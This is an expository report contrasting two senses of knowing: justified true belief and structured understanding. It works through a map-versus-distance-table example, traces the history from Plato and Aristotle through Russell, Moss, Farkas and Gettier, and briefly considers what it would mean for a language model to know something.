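# Two senses of knowing: justified true belief and knowledge of how the world is

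## What the two senses of knowing are

Most modern work in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, deals with knowledge of facts, such as knowing that a shop is open or that eighty-four is not a prime number. But people also say that a taxi driver knows the city or that a mechanic knows engines, and then they seem to mean something larger, an understanding of some part of the world and how its pieces fit together. In this report, the epistemic sense of knowing is knowledge of facts, which consists in standing in the right relation to a truth, classically by believing it with justification. The ontological sense, named after ontology, the study of what exists, is the larger kind of knowing, which consists in having a grasp or representation of what exists and how it is structured.

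Neither "epistemic" nor "ontological" is a standard label for a sense of knowing. Philosophers use "epistemic" for anything to do with knowledge, so many of them would find "the epistemic sense of knowing" redundant. Bertrand Russell distinguished knowledge of truths from knowledge of things. *From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) separates instrumental knowledge, which is reliable success at tasks, from worldly knowledge, which draws on a model of the world. These pairs resemble the epistemic and ontological senses but don't match them exactly. The established literature closest to the ontological sense uses the term "understanding".

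### Believing a truth with justification

The traditional definition of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out at length, has three clauses. A person S knows that p exactly when all of these hold:

1. p is true;
2. S holds the belief that p;
3. S has justification for holding it.

The letter p stands for a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses. An English sentence and its German translation express the same proposition. *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (Camp 2018) gives the usual features of a proposition: someone can believe it, several people can share it, and it can be assessed as true or false.

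Truth here depends on how things are, whether or not anyone can show it. If you toss a coin and never look at it, it may be true that it landed heads even though nobody can tell. Nobody can know what is false, so the spectators who "knew" that the home team would lose, before it came back and won, did not know it. Most philosophers treat that use of "knew" as exaggeration. Nicholas Maxwell has objected that people seem to know false theories, such as Newtonian physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge* replies that the definition covers only knowledge of propositions, and that knowing a theory is something else.

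Belief in the second clause means outright belief. Thinking that the home team will probably win isn't enough; the believer has to have settled the question. Some philosophers doubt that knowledge requires this. Colin Radford imagined a man, Albert, who takes a history quiz convinced that he is guessing. Albert correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and gets most of the other questions right too. Radford concluded that Albert had learned the date and still knew it, without believing it. Opponents reply either that Albert tacitly believes it or that he is too unsure to know it.

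The third clause, justification, rules out lucky guesses. Someone who is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails has a true belief if it does, but did not know it would. Justification requires that the belief rest on its support in the right way, but not that the believer has ever produced an argument for it (hardly anyone has tried to justify the belief that five plus five is ten). Suppose Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and believes the neighbourhood is dangerous because a black cat crossed the street. She has good reason for the belief but does not hold it for that reason. Philosophers disagree about whether justification depends only on the believer's own mind or also on outside facts, such as how often the process that produced the belief yields truths. They mostly agree that the three clauses are not enough for knowledge, because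 in some cases, named after Edmund Gettier, a justified belief is true by luck.

### Grasping how things are

The word "grasp" recurs in writing on the ontological sense. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, traces the idea to the Greek *episteme*, the root of "epistemology". Several scholars would translate *episteme* as something close to "understanding", meaning the ability to see how the parts of the world are systematically related. On this view, a person grasps a set of connections, or a structure whose parts depend on one another, whereas the traditional definition concerns a single true proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates this with an accurate map of Midtown Manhattan, which lets someone see how the streets and landmarks lie relative to one another. In John Greco's terms, the map is the vehicle of understanding and Midtown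 itself is the object.

This sense also has a success condition, since a map can be wrong, but the condition is looser than truth. Unlike a proposition, which is either true or not, a map can be accurate by degrees. It may be accurate to the nearest hundred metres, or right about the streets and wrong about the parks. Philosophers disagree about how much error a grasp can contain and still count as understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that if every belief had to be true, one small mistake would strip an expert of all understanding of the field. Catherine Elgin goes further and allows false beliefs at the centre. Copernicus's theory falsely had the Earth going round the sun in a circle, yet it was an advance in understanding the planets. A student who gets a bad grade and says "I thought I understood this" is a counterexample to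 the most permissive views. That retraction would make no sense if a coherent picture were enough, whatever its relation to the facts.

### Five towns on a straight road

Five towns, A to E, lie in that order on a straight road, at kilometres 0, 4, 9, 15 and 22. Ruth has learned the distance between every pair of them, ten distances in all, from a table she has good reason to trust:

| km | B | C | D | E |
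|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 9 | 15 | 22 |
| **B** | | 5 | 11 | 18 |
| **C** | | | 6 | 13 |
| **D** | | | | 7 |

Omar has never seen the table. He carries the road in his head, with the five towns at their positions.

Ruth's ten numbers contain a lot of repetition. There are four gaps between neighbouring towns, of 4, 5, 6 and 7 kilometres, and every distance in the table is either a gap or a sum of adjacent gaps: B to E, for example, is 5 + 6 + 7 = 18. Four numbers therefore fix all ten. (In general n towns on a line have n(n − 1)/2 distances but only n − 1 gaps, so fifty towns would give Ruth 1,225 distances to learn, and 49 gaps would settle them.)

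Ruth can work out the layout. The largest distance, 22, must be between the two ends of the road, and the distances from A then locate each remaining town. She cannot tell which end is west, because the mirror image of the road has the same ten distances, but otherwise she recovers everything Omar has. Multidimensional scaling, a general statistical method for this, turns a set of proximities into a map-like arrangement of points. Furlough tested it as a way of measuring people's mental maps in *Comparing the Ability to Measure and Represent Cognitive Maps*. So Omar has hardly any more information than Ruth, but he has it in a different form.

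The form matters once something changes. Suppose a new reservoir floods C, and its residents rebuild the town two kilometres nearer to E. Omar has to move only C, from kilometre 9 to kilometre 11. Ruth has to correct four distances: A–C rises from 9 to 11 and B–C from 5 to 7, while C–D falls from 6 to 4 and C–E from 13 to 11. If she corrects only A–C, she will believe that A is 4 kilometres from B, B is 5 from C, and A is 11 from C, which cannot all be true of any three places on a flat map.

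Camp uses this as the test that distinguishes maps from sentences. Moving a marker on a map changes its spatial relations to all the other markers at once, so nobody could draw a map on which only some of them had changed. It is easy to update only some of a set of separate sentences, and people often do. Her point applies most directly to drawn maps. If Omar had only memorised five numbers, he would have to subtract to get a distance (11 − 4 = 7 for B to C), but he would still have only one number to correct, and the distances he then worked out would agree with one another.

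If Omar got his positions from a survey he had reason to trust, he knows in both senses. He knows the layout, and he has justified true beliefs about the distances he reads off it.

Before she works anything out, Ruth knows only in the epistemic sense. She has ten justified true beliefs, but if someone asks which towns she would pass on the way from A to D, she has to calculate the answer. She is like a student who has memorised many facts from a textbook but understands very little.

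The reverse case is harder to classify. Suppose Lena dreams of five towns on a road, wakes up convinced, and happens to have every position right. She doesn't know any of the distances in the epistemic sense, because she has no justification for them. She does have an accurate representation, but whether she knows in the ontological sense depends on how much luck is compatible with grasping something, and philosophers disagree about that. Jonathan Kvanvig describes someone who reads a history of the Comanche full of errors and whose dyslexia, by a miracle, turns each error into a truth. He thinks such a reader could come to understand the subject. Duncan Pritchard and others object that an accurate grasp has to come from a reliable source. Lena would probably fail Kvanvig's standard too, since he still requires the grasp to fit the person's evidence, and she has none.

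A printed road map is a purer example. It represents the layout but believes nothing, so the traditional definition does not apply to it. Few people would say that the map knows where the towns are. In Greco's terms, it is a vehicle by which somebody else can know. The example shows that a representation can be separate from a knower, so finding an accurate representation does not settle whether anyone or anything is using it to grasp the world.

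The last traveller has heard a rumour that D lies between A and B and estimates all the distances from that. This person doesn't know the layout or the distances in either sense.

The two senses also overlap, because a belief must match how the world is to be true. Ruth can believe with justification that B lies between A and C, and that proposition is about how the world is arranged. Critics raised a similar point against Wesley Salmon's distinction between "ontic" and "epistemic" accounts of scientific explanation. They asked why an epistemic account should not be ontic as well, given that knowledge has to be true and so already involves the world. The epistemic sense, like the ontological sense, therefore relates a knower to reality and is not only about minds. The difference is that the epistemic sense concerns how a person stands to each truth taken singly, while the ontological sense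 concerns how far a whole representation matches the arrangement of the things it stands for.

### Contrasts that are easy to confuse with this one

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is distinct from knowing that something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* lists knowing how as a customary third kind of knowledge, beside knowing propositions and being acquainted with things. The ontological sense differs from knowing how, because a person can have either without the other. A bus driver may get from A to E every morning by habit and be unable to say where D is, while Omar may know the layout without knowing how to drive. The two are still related, since a grasp of structure shows in what people can do. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen. Some philosophers,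 including Elgin, think such abilities go beyond mere belief. Emily Sullivan replies that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too, since to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to get the colour right if it changes.

Statisticians also distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Before a coin toss, the outcome is a matter of chance in the usual model. After the toss, while the coin is still covered, the outcome is settled and the uncertainty comes only from not knowing it. This distinction is about why someone is unsure, and it doesn't match the distinction between the two senses of knowing. Ruth could be ignorant of a distance and Omar of a position, with no chance involved in either case.

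The word "ontology" causes more confusion, because computer scientists use it for schemes of categories. Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, distinguish four meanings. An ontology can be a document, such as a downloadable file listing chemical entities. It can be the way a person or group conceives of a domain, as when a historian describes human anatomy according to Galen. It can also be the categories that really exist in some part of the world and the relations between them. Finally, it can be a theory of a text's commitments, meaning the kinds of thing that must exist if the text is true. They used this last meaning to study ChatGPT's answers, partly because it lets them describe a text without assuming that whatever produced it has concepts. The commitments they found were not always consistent. In a single session, ChatGPT described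 national flags as both physical and abstract, and then as physical and not abstract.

*Ontological knowledge* also has a technical use. *Do PLMs Know and Understand Ontological Knowledge?* (2023) applies the phrase to facts about classes and properties, such as that a person is a kind of animal, or that only a person can be a member of a sports team. Someone could know each of these propositions in the epistemic sense and still understand how the categories relate to one another no better than Ruth understands the road.

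### What a language model is, and why "what does it know?" is ambiguous

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, the program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The computation depends on the model's weights, which are often many billions of numbers. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights a little at a time so that its predictions improve. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, but for each piece of text the model computes new intermediate numbers, called activations, to reach its prediction. After the first round of training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on feedback, so that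 it responds helpfully instead of merely continuing the text. Much of the effort to improve models now goes into this later stage, called post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international scientific report of that name.

Suppose a model is asked how far B is from D and correctly outputs "11 kilometres". It would be natural to say that the model knows the distance. In the epistemic sense, this means that the model believes the proposition and has justification for it, so one has to decide whether a text predictor has beliefs at all and what could justify them. In the ontological sense, it means that something in the weights or activations is arranged as the towns are, and that the model uses it. The output alone does not show whether the model knows the distance in either sense. A model could give all ten distances correctly with only the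 equivalent of Ruth's table inside it, or have the layout and still output a wrong number. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the appearance of knowledge to a confusion between strings of symbols and their meanings. Plausible text, it argues, makes a model look knowledgeable when it does not know in the human sense. This may be correct, but "the human sense" covers both Ruth and Omar, and showing that a model is like Ruth requires different evidence from showing that it is like Omar.

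## From Plato to Russell: knowing things and knowing truths

Farkas (2019), in *Objectual knowledge*, quotes a typical opening claim for a book on epistemology, that people since Plato have thought knowing requires a true and adequately justified belief. Antognazza (2020) disputes this history, arguing that the analysis is neither standard nor traditional, and that even over thousands of years it is hard to find major philosophers who framed the problem that way. On one reading, Plato and Aristotle thought that to know a thing was to have it open to view, rather than hidden or strange, and that a person could know a friend or a craft in this way as well as a fact.

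### Plato and Aristotle

Translators usually render Plato's *epistēmē* as "knowledge". Jessica Moss, a philosopher at New York University, argued in a 2021 book that Plato meant something more demanding, "a deep grasp of ultimate reality". *Plato's Epistemology*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out her case. A modern philosopher would say that one person can know a fact that another merely believes, because their evidence differs. On Moss's reading, Plato instead distinguishes *epistēmē* from *doxa*, or opinion, by their objects. His model is the senses, since sight is defined by its object, colour. *Epistēmē* is the power to grasp what fully is, which means the forms, such as justice itself, which never change and which only the intellect can reach. *Doxa* is a response to how things seem in the changing world that people see and touch.

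On a strict reading, this means that nobody could have *epistēmē* that a particular verdict was just, or mere opinion about justice itself. This reading dominated scholarship until about 1960, and the reviewer finds something fundamentally right in it but objects to the strict version. In the *Republic*, Socrates implies that he has only *doxa* about the form of the good. Two powers can also share an object, since people see and touch the same things. The reviewer prefers to say that *epistēmē* requires firm contact between the mind and the forms, whatever the person is judging. On either version, Plato is asking in these dialogues what the mind is in touch with, rather than what a true belief needs to become knowledge.

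Moss (2025), in *Knowledge-that Is Knowledge-of*, finds a more general notion in Aristotle, who applied the noun *gnōsis* and related verbs to perception, experience, craft, practical wisdom, science and philosophy. She takes him to mean that these are all ways of being well acquainted with reality. Part of her evidence is a passage in the *Protrepticus* where Aristotle wrote that people avoid death because the soul flees what is obscure and unknown to it, and that for the same reason they enjoy familiar people and call them friends. He took this as a sign that people love knowledge, which follows only if knowing in general resembles knowing a friend.

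Aristotle described facts in the same terms. A person with practical wisdom has become familiar through experience with facts such as that heavy water is bad and that this water is heavy. The familiarity deepens with more learning. Beginners are surprised that the diagonal of a square has no common measure with its side, but a geometer would be astonished if it turned out to have one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle*, his theory was not mainly a response to the possibility that people are grossly deceived about the world. That may be why he could describe knowledge without first asking what entitles anyone to a belief.

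"Acquaintance" is too narrow a translation of *gnōsis*, though. Burnyeat, in *Episteme*, draws on a 1963 study in which the linguist John Lyons classified every knowledge word in Plato. The related verb *gignōskein* takes a person as its object 27 times, and a that-clause or an indirect question 66 times. Burnyeat concludes that it expresses both knowing things and knowing facts, but he warns that the figures for Plato do not carry over to Aristotle in every respect. The figures count against scholars who wanted the verb to mean acquaintance *as opposed to* knowledge of facts. Moss can accept them, because she thinks Aristotle moved between the two kinds of knowledge without seeing any need to separate them.

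### The road to Larissa and the jury

Two passages in Plato look like early versions of the justified true belief definition. In the *Meno*, Socrates compares two guides to the town of Larissa. One knows the way. The other has never been there and does not really know, but has the right opinion about which road it is. Both guides get their travellers to Larissa, so Meno wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works could walk away if left loose. True opinions also slip away until their owner ties them down with "causal reasoning", and then they become knowledge and stay. That phrase is from W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation; the one in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Text Analysis Presentation* has "an account of the reason why".

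An account of why something is so is different from a reason to believe it, so that phrase does not mean justification, the third condition on top of truth and belief, although it sounds similar. A traveller who asks an honest local has a good reason to believe that the left fork goes to Larissa, but may have no idea why the road runs there. Socrates also says that the tying down is recollection, the soul's recovery of something it already had, which has no counterpart in the modern definition. He says that he is only conjecturing, although he would claim to know that right opinion and knowledge differ. He concludes that true opinion is no worse than knowledge as a guide to action.

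The other passage comes from Plato's *Theaetetus*, which Harold North Fowler translated in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* dates the dialogue to about 369 BC. Theaetetus, a young mathematician, has proposed that knowledge is true opinion. Socrates replies with a counterexample from the law courts. Speakers, limited by a water-clock, have too little time to teach a jury the truth about a robbery that had no eyewitnesses, but they can still persuade the jury. If the jurors reach the correct verdict from hearsay, about something a person can know only by having seen it, they have a true opinion without knowledge.

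Socrates calls the jurors rightly persuaded, which suggests that they have good reasons, but he says they were not there to see what happened. This fits the idea of knowledge as contact with the thing known at least as well as the idea of knowledge as justified belief.

Theaetetus then remembers hearing someone say that knowledge is true opinion with an account (*logos* in Greek, "reason" in Fowler's version). This is the nearest Plato comes to the modern definition, and Socrates spends the rest of the dialogue arguing against it. He considers three meanings of "account". The first is putting one's thought into words, which almost anyone can do. The second is going through a thing's elements in order. But a pupil can spell "Theaetetus" correctly and then begin "Theodorus" with a T instead of a Th, which shows that he never knew the first syllable. The third is saying what distinguishes a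 thing from everything else, as when someone describes the sun as the brightest of the heavenly bodies.

Socrates answers this one with a dilemma. If the account adds only a right *opinion* about what distinguishes Theaetetus, it adds nothing, because Socrates must already have that difference in mind to have an opinion about Theaetetus rather than another man with a snub nose. If it adds *knowledge* of the difference, the definition is circular, because it defines knowledge as right opinion plus knowledge. Socrates concludes that knowledge is not perception, true opinion, or true opinion with an account, and the dialogue ends without a definition. Plato therefore considered something close to justified true belief and had Socrates reject it.

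### Russell's division

Bertrand Russell gave the contrast between things and truths its modern form in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He was answering an argument for idealism, the view that reality is in some way mental, which relied on the slogan that we cannot know that anything exists which we do not know. Russell thought this sounded obvious only because "know" changes its sense halfway through. When we know *that* something exists, we have knowledge of truths, the kind that applies to beliefs and judgements. When we know the thing itself, we have knowledge of things. The French verbs *savoir* and *connaître* mark roughly this difference, as do the German *wissen* and *kennen*. With the two senses separated, the slogan means that nobody can truly judge that a thing exists without being acquainted with it. That is false, since Russell had never met the Emperor of China but truly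 judged that he existed.

He then divided knowledge of things in two. A person knows by acquaintance whatever they are directly aware of, without relying on inference or knowledge of truths. Someone looking at a table is acquainted with its colour and apparent shape, which Russell called sense-data. They know the table itself only by description, as the physical object that causes those sense-data. Knowing a thing by description means knowing that exactly one thing fits a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". Russell allowed acquaintance with remembered sense-data, with one's own thoughts and feelings, probably with oneself, and with general ideas such as whiteness, but not with physical objects or other minds. Bismarck may have been acquainted with himself, but his friends knew him only through the look and sound of his body, and later generations know him by such descriptions as "the first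 Chancellor of the German Empire".

Russell still treated acquaintance as the foundation of all other knowledge. He held that anyone who understands a proposition must be acquainted with all its constituents, since otherwise they would not know what they were supposing. So on his view, knowledge of truths depends on knowledge of a very few things, most of them private.

Neither of Russell's two kinds is the ontological sense of knowing. He wrote that when he saw a shade of brown he knew the colour "perfectly and completely". Acquaintance of that sort has no degrees, and it doesn't require any grasp of how one thing is related to others. Knowledge by description can involve a great deal of structure, but Russell held that it always rests on some knowledge of truths. Farkas complains that much or all of it is simply factual knowledge.

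### How philosophy settled on truths

Russell introduced the two kinds of knowledge as equals. By Burnyeat's account, Gilbert Ryle's contrast between knowing how and knowing that joined Russell's in the 1940s to produce a list of three: knowing that, knowing how and knowing by acquaintance. From A. J. Ayer's *The Problem of Knowledge* (1956) onwards, textbooks more or less had to begin with this list. Scholars of Greek philosophy also took it up, and for some twenty years they argued over whether Plato had distinguished the three clearly. Burnyeat remarks that those who decided he had not thought less of him for it, and that it did not occur to them to doubt the list instead.

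Duncan (2021), in *Suppose We Know Things*, reports that every introduction to epistemology he knew of from the previous twenty years either dropped knowledge of things after the opening pages or left it out. He declines to speculate about why. Russell may be partly responsible, because he defined acquaintance so narrowly that cities, tables and friends all counted as known only by description, which rests on knowledge of truths. Most philosophers later gave up on sense-data, and they could easily have concluded that nothing worth studying remained in knowledge of things. Meanwhile, epistemologists were busy trying to define knowledge of truths as a kind of belief.

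### Moss's argument that knowing a fact is like knowing a person

Moss wants to reverse this. She thinks there is one kind of knowledge, which she calls by the Greek word *gnosis*, and knowing that something is the case is one variety of it. She also coins a verb, to "gno".

Moss starts with the range of things people say they know, such as friends, Namibia, tree-frogs, quantum mechanics and the taste of Marmite. She argues that knowing is the same relation in all these cases, different as they look, because people come to have it in the same way. A person, for example, is at first a stranger, and you may not even be aware that she exists. Then you get what Moss calls a window onto her, such as a meeting, a biography or a friend's description. If you pay attention, and no serious confusion gets in the way, you have a "revealing encounter" and she registers in your mind. You now know her,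 if only slightly, and can do something you couldn't before, such as recognise her in the street. Through further encounters you may come to know her well, and eventually to understand her.

On Moss's characterisation of gnosis, you gno something only if it has come into view for you, by a route that suits that kind of thing, far enough to give you some suitable mental facility with it. How well you gno it depends on how far it has come into view. For a colour, the best route is sight, and the facility is telling that colour from similar ones. For a theorem, the route might be a proof, and the facility is being able to state it. Moss does not present this as a full analysis, and doubts that anyone can give one.

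Gnosis comes in degrees because both its parts do. A person can grasp more of a thing, and grasp it more deeply, and their facility with it grows accordingly. For Moss, understanding is a high degree of gnosis. Gnosis also differs from Russell's acquaintance, because a person may see something without coming to gno it at all, and may gno a great deal about ancient Troy without ever having been near it.

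Moss then turns to facts, which she treats simply as ways that things are. A fact can be unknown to you, as when you are wondering about the weather. Then you gain access to it, perhaps by looking out of a window, and register that it is raining. Now you can recognise the same fact in another guise ("The weather's bad today." "Yes, I know."), draw inferences from it, or go and find an umbrella. Both parts of the characterisation therefore hold for facts. Ordinary speech gives her some support, since lawyers ask witnesses whether they are "familiar with the fact that" something happened. In languages with two verbs for knowing, the phrase "the fact that" goes with the verb used for knowing people.

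But knowing that it is raining involves believing it, and knowing a person doesn't seem to consist in a belief. Moss replies that people register each kind of thing in the medium that suits it. A map represents the layout of a neighbourhood well, so the best way to take in the layout is to form a mental map. Propositions represent facts well, so the best way to take in a fact is to form a proposition and rely on it, which is to believe it. The belief is true because the thing registered is a fact. On her account, then, knowing that p is gnosis of the fact that p, and this gnosis consists in a true belief that p.

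This explains why knowledge of facts seems to be all or nothing, while gnosis comes in degrees. Someone who half hears the news and gathers that something bad is happening in Ukraine already fully knows that. When she learns that Russia has invaded, and why, she comes to gno the situation better, but she does not *know that* something bad is happening to any greater degree than before.

Luck is the hardest test, because a belief that is true by accident isn't knowledge. Moss thinks that her account handles this without an extra clause, and she argues for it with a partly true story. Manti has been exchanging messages with "Lennay", a musical, multilingual Stanford student of 22, but a former football teammate is writing her messages as a hoax. Stanford happens to have a student called Lennay who fits every detail. Manti's impressions match her, but he doesn't know her, because she isn't the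 one sending the messages. Moss says the same of a person who reads the right time off a stopped clock, since the belief matches the fact but the clock gives the person no access to it. Similarly, she says that someone who makes up a map that happens to fit a real neighbourhood does not gno the neighbourhood. Lena, who dreamed the positions of the five towns, would therefore not know the road in any sense.

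The weak point is the notion of a window. If the only way to tell whether someone has a window onto a fact is to ask whether they know it, the account explains nothing. Moss acknowledges this danger, but she offers no general conditions for windows and instead checks her judgements by comparison with knowing people. The comparison sometimes leads her to disagree with common opinion. Suppose that all but one of the women writing to Manti are fakes, and by luck he answers the real one, Lana. He still gets to know her. Moss accepts that a person can likewise know a fact through a window they were lucky to find, though many epistemologists think this kind of luck rules out knowledge.

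If she is right, Meno's puzzle has an easy answer. People who say they want the truth usually mean that they want the thing itself cleared up, not that they want their beliefs to be true. A true belief that they came to by accident doesn't clear it up for them.

### The case for reducing things to facts

Farkas, by contrast, doubts that there is any knowledge of things beyond knowledge of facts. She begins by showing that grammar is weak evidence for it. "Meno knows the way to Larissa" could mean that he has often walked it, but it could also be true if he has memorised the directions and never made the trip. In that case he knows which road leads to Larissa, which comes down to knowing a proposition, such as that the E75 leads from Athens to Larissa. Knowing your rights or the rules of a game is also propositional.

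Knowing a person is harder to reduce to knowing facts, because it seems to require dealings in which each treats the other as a "you". Farkas agrees that no list of facts amounts to this, but she argues that what the facts leave out is a social and emotional attitude, like the care between friends, and not a cognitive achievement. She illustrates the point with a mock analysis of knowing someone in the biblical sense, another important relation that tends to produce knowledge but that epistemologists are right to leave alone. So either knowing a thing reduces to knowing facts, or the remainder isn't knowledge in the sense that epistemologists study.

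The second half of this dilemma assumes that knowledge of facts is the central case and settles what counts as knowledge. Farkas states this assumption explicitly, and Moss denies it. Moss has no decisive reply to the first half, which does not depend on the assumption. She leaves open whether gnosis of an object consists entirely of gnosis of facts about it, and says only that, if it does, those facts are themselves objects of gnosis.

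Others think that neither kind of knowledge reduces to the other. Duncan (2018), in *Knowledge of things*, argues that awareness of objects and properties is itself knowledge: "Seeing isn't believing, but it is knowing." His later paper applies this to the old puzzle of the speckled hen. You see a hen with 48 speckles, all in plain view, but you are not justified in believing that there are 48. Duncan says that you know *of* the 48 speckles without knowing *that* there are 48. *Acquaintance, Knowledge, and Luck* also treats the two as different kinds of knowledge, which share a name because they are connected through a central kind. Farkas regards acquaintance as the most promising route to a separate knowledge of things, but she wants a reason to call it knowledge rather than just a source of knowledge. For example, she can see the person at the next café table without knowing that person.

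### Knowing a city

Both Farkas and Moss use cities as examples. For Farkas, to know Budapest a person must have spent time there and be able to get around. Moss thinks that this is only the most familiar way of knowing a place, and that a documentary can also provide a window. Their accounts give these results for four people:

| | Farkas | Moss |
|---|---|---|
| Nora has lived in Budapest for years | knows it | knows it well |
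| Emil has studied Budapest closely but never visited | knows many facts about it | knows it, though not from personal experience |
| Ada once saw Budapest from a train | does not know it | knows it barely, if she could recognise it again |
| Ivo invented a map that happens to match Budapest | does not know it | does not know it |

The disagreement about Emil is partly over the word "know", and Moss grants that "she knows Kansas" normally implies a visit. The more serious question is what Nora has that Emil lacks. Farkas says that knowing a place may involve nothing beyond factual and practical knowledge gained through repeated visits. This is weaker than the claim that knowing a city is just knowing facts about it, because practical knowledge includes the skill of getting around. But some philosophers hold that such skills are themselves knowledge of facts. If they and Farkas are both right,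 knowing a city is just knowing facts about it after all.

On that view the ontological sense is not a separate kind of knowing. Nora has a large stock of epistemic knowledge in a form she can use on the street. The form matters in practice, as it did with Omar, who had the layout of the five towns, and Ruth, who had the table of distances, but a reductionist can describe this as a difference in how a person stores and applies facts. On Moss's view the two senses belong together for the opposite reason, because the epistemic sense is a special case of gnosis and the ontological sense corresponds to its higher degrees, where the object has a structure to grasp. To know that the Danube runs through Budapest is to have a small part of reality revealed, and to know Budapest well is to have much more of it revealed, with its connections. There are two kinds of knowledge only if Duncan is right,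 and his examples, such as a colour or a hen's speckles, are things a person can take in at a look, which nobody can do with the layout of a whole city from its streets.

The two reductions differ most clearly in how they treat a knower without beliefs. A stray dog might be able to cross Budapest by any route and find a new one when a bridge closes. If knowing a city requires knowing facts, and knowing facts requires believing propositions, then a dog without such beliefs has only a skill and doesn't know Budapest. Moss thinks that animals can arguably be well acquainted with facts without representing any propositions, so on her account the dog could know the city, even better than Emil does.

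## How knowledge came to be defined as justified true belief, and why the definition failed

The argument that a dog without beliefs cannot know Budapest assumes that knowing a fact involves believing it. Until about 1950, many English-speaking philosophers would have rejected that assumption. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh, 2025) surveys nine epistemology textbooks from 1899 to 1959 and finds few attempts to define knowledge, most of them concerned with knowledge of things. Walter Smith, for example, wrote in 1899 that knowing is a mental act in which the object is present to the mind, either "in copy", as with external things, or more intimately, as when people examine their own thoughts.

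Many of these philosophers also held that knowing excludes believing. John Cook Wilson, who dominated Oxford philosophy around 1900, wrote that a man who knows something "does not believe at all what he knows". On this view, knowing is a direct grasp of an object and cannot go wrong, and people believe only when they lack that grasp. This rules out defining knowledge as belief plus some further condition, and several textbook authors concluded that nobody can define it at all.

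### How knowing became a kind of believing

Verhaegh traces the search for exact conditions for knowledge to Britain in the late 1940s. In 1912 Russell had briefly considered defining knowledge as true belief validly deduced from known premises, but he gave this up and concluded that knowledge is "not a precise conception". Between the wars, analytic philosophers wrote mostly about meaning. They returned to knowledge after 1945, often to attack logical positivism, which held that a statement about the world means something only if experience could verify it. In a 1947 lecture, A. J. Ayer, the movement's main advocate in Britain, called the supposed mental acts of knowing and believing "largely mythological". He thought that the verbs "know" and "believe" describe dispositions, or tendencies to act and speak in certain ways. A. D. Woozley, who belonged to the same Oxford discussion group,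 pointed out in 1949 that his wife knew that milk boils over easily, although she almost never thought of it while boiling milk.

Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France and someone who merely believes it will give the same answer when asked, so a definition of knowledge has to identify some other difference between them. Ayer proposed that the knower's belief is true and supported by good evidence. Woozley was stricter and required the knower to be right about the evidence and about how it bears on the question.

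Norman Malcolm, at Cornell University, reached a similar view in 1952 by imagining what people would say in different situations. You and some friends are about to walk in a gorge, and you tell them that there will be water in it. If there is water but you had no reason to think so, they will say that you were right but not that you knew. If you saw a lot of water there this morning, and there still is, they will say that you knew. If you saw the same water this morning but the gorge turns out to be dry, they will say that you only believed it. Your evidence and confidence are the same in the last two situations, so Malcolm inferred that knowing something can differ from believing it only in that the belief is true. He also thought that a knower has to feel confident, but Woozley disputed this with the example of an excellent student who answers every exam question correctly while feeling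 very unsure.

In 1952 Gilbert Ryle reported "quite a vogue nowadays" for saying that knowing something means having a true belief and reasons for it. Edmund Gettier refuted this definition eleven years later, using the same method that Norman Malcolm had used to support it. Gettier had been a graduate student at Cornell and named Malcolm as the "dominant influence" on his development.

### Whether the definition was ever traditional

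Like Antognazza, Dutant (2015) denies in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis* that philosophers had accepted this definition since Plato, though he accepts that Gettier refuted it. Those who look for earlier statements of the definition usually cite only Plato, Kant and Russell. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm, whose definitions Gettier quoted, did not claim to be reviving an old view. Chisholm first offered his version as a suggestion, called it "common" in 1966, after Gettier's paper, and called it "traditional" only in 1977.

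Encyclopedias' accounts of the traditional view of knowledge changed over the same period. In 1960 Ryle still wrote that philosophers had traditionally taken knowledge to be an infallible state of mind, but in 1967 Anthony Quinton gave justified true belief as the traditional definition and said that Gettier had refuted it. Le Morvan (2024), in *More on knowledge before Gettier*, also rejects the claim that this definition was traditional and asks when the claim first appeared. Dutant's evidence suggests that it caught on between 1960 and 1967, though Russell had called a similar definition traditional in 1948.

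Cook Wilson and his followers had cited Plato in support of their view that knowing is not believing. In the 1950s, as more philosophers defined knowledge as a kind of belief, historians began to find the same idea in Plato's dialogues. Norman Gulley argued in 1962 that Plato separates knowledge from belief only when he is discussing expert knowledge of the forms, and that everyday knowledge, such as knowing the way to Larissa, is not different in kind from true belief. A year later Gettier wrote in a footnote that Plato was "perhaps accepting" a definition like justified true belief in the *Meno*. By the late 1960s, according to Verhaegh, epistemologists were routinely citing Plato for this definition.

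The critics of the story agree less about what the older view was. Antognazza, like Cook Wilson, thinks knowing and believing are incompatible. Dutant thinks nearly all Western philosophers until the mid-twentieth century took knowledge to be a belief with a "discernible mark of truth". A mark of truth is a feature that only true beliefs can have, and it is discernible if a sufficiently attentive person can always tell whether a belief has it. Descartes's clarity and distinctness is the model. Dutant offers this as a simplified hypothesis, not an established result. But on both accounts a person who knows cannot be wrong, whereas the definition Gettier attacked allows a person to be fully justified in believing something false.

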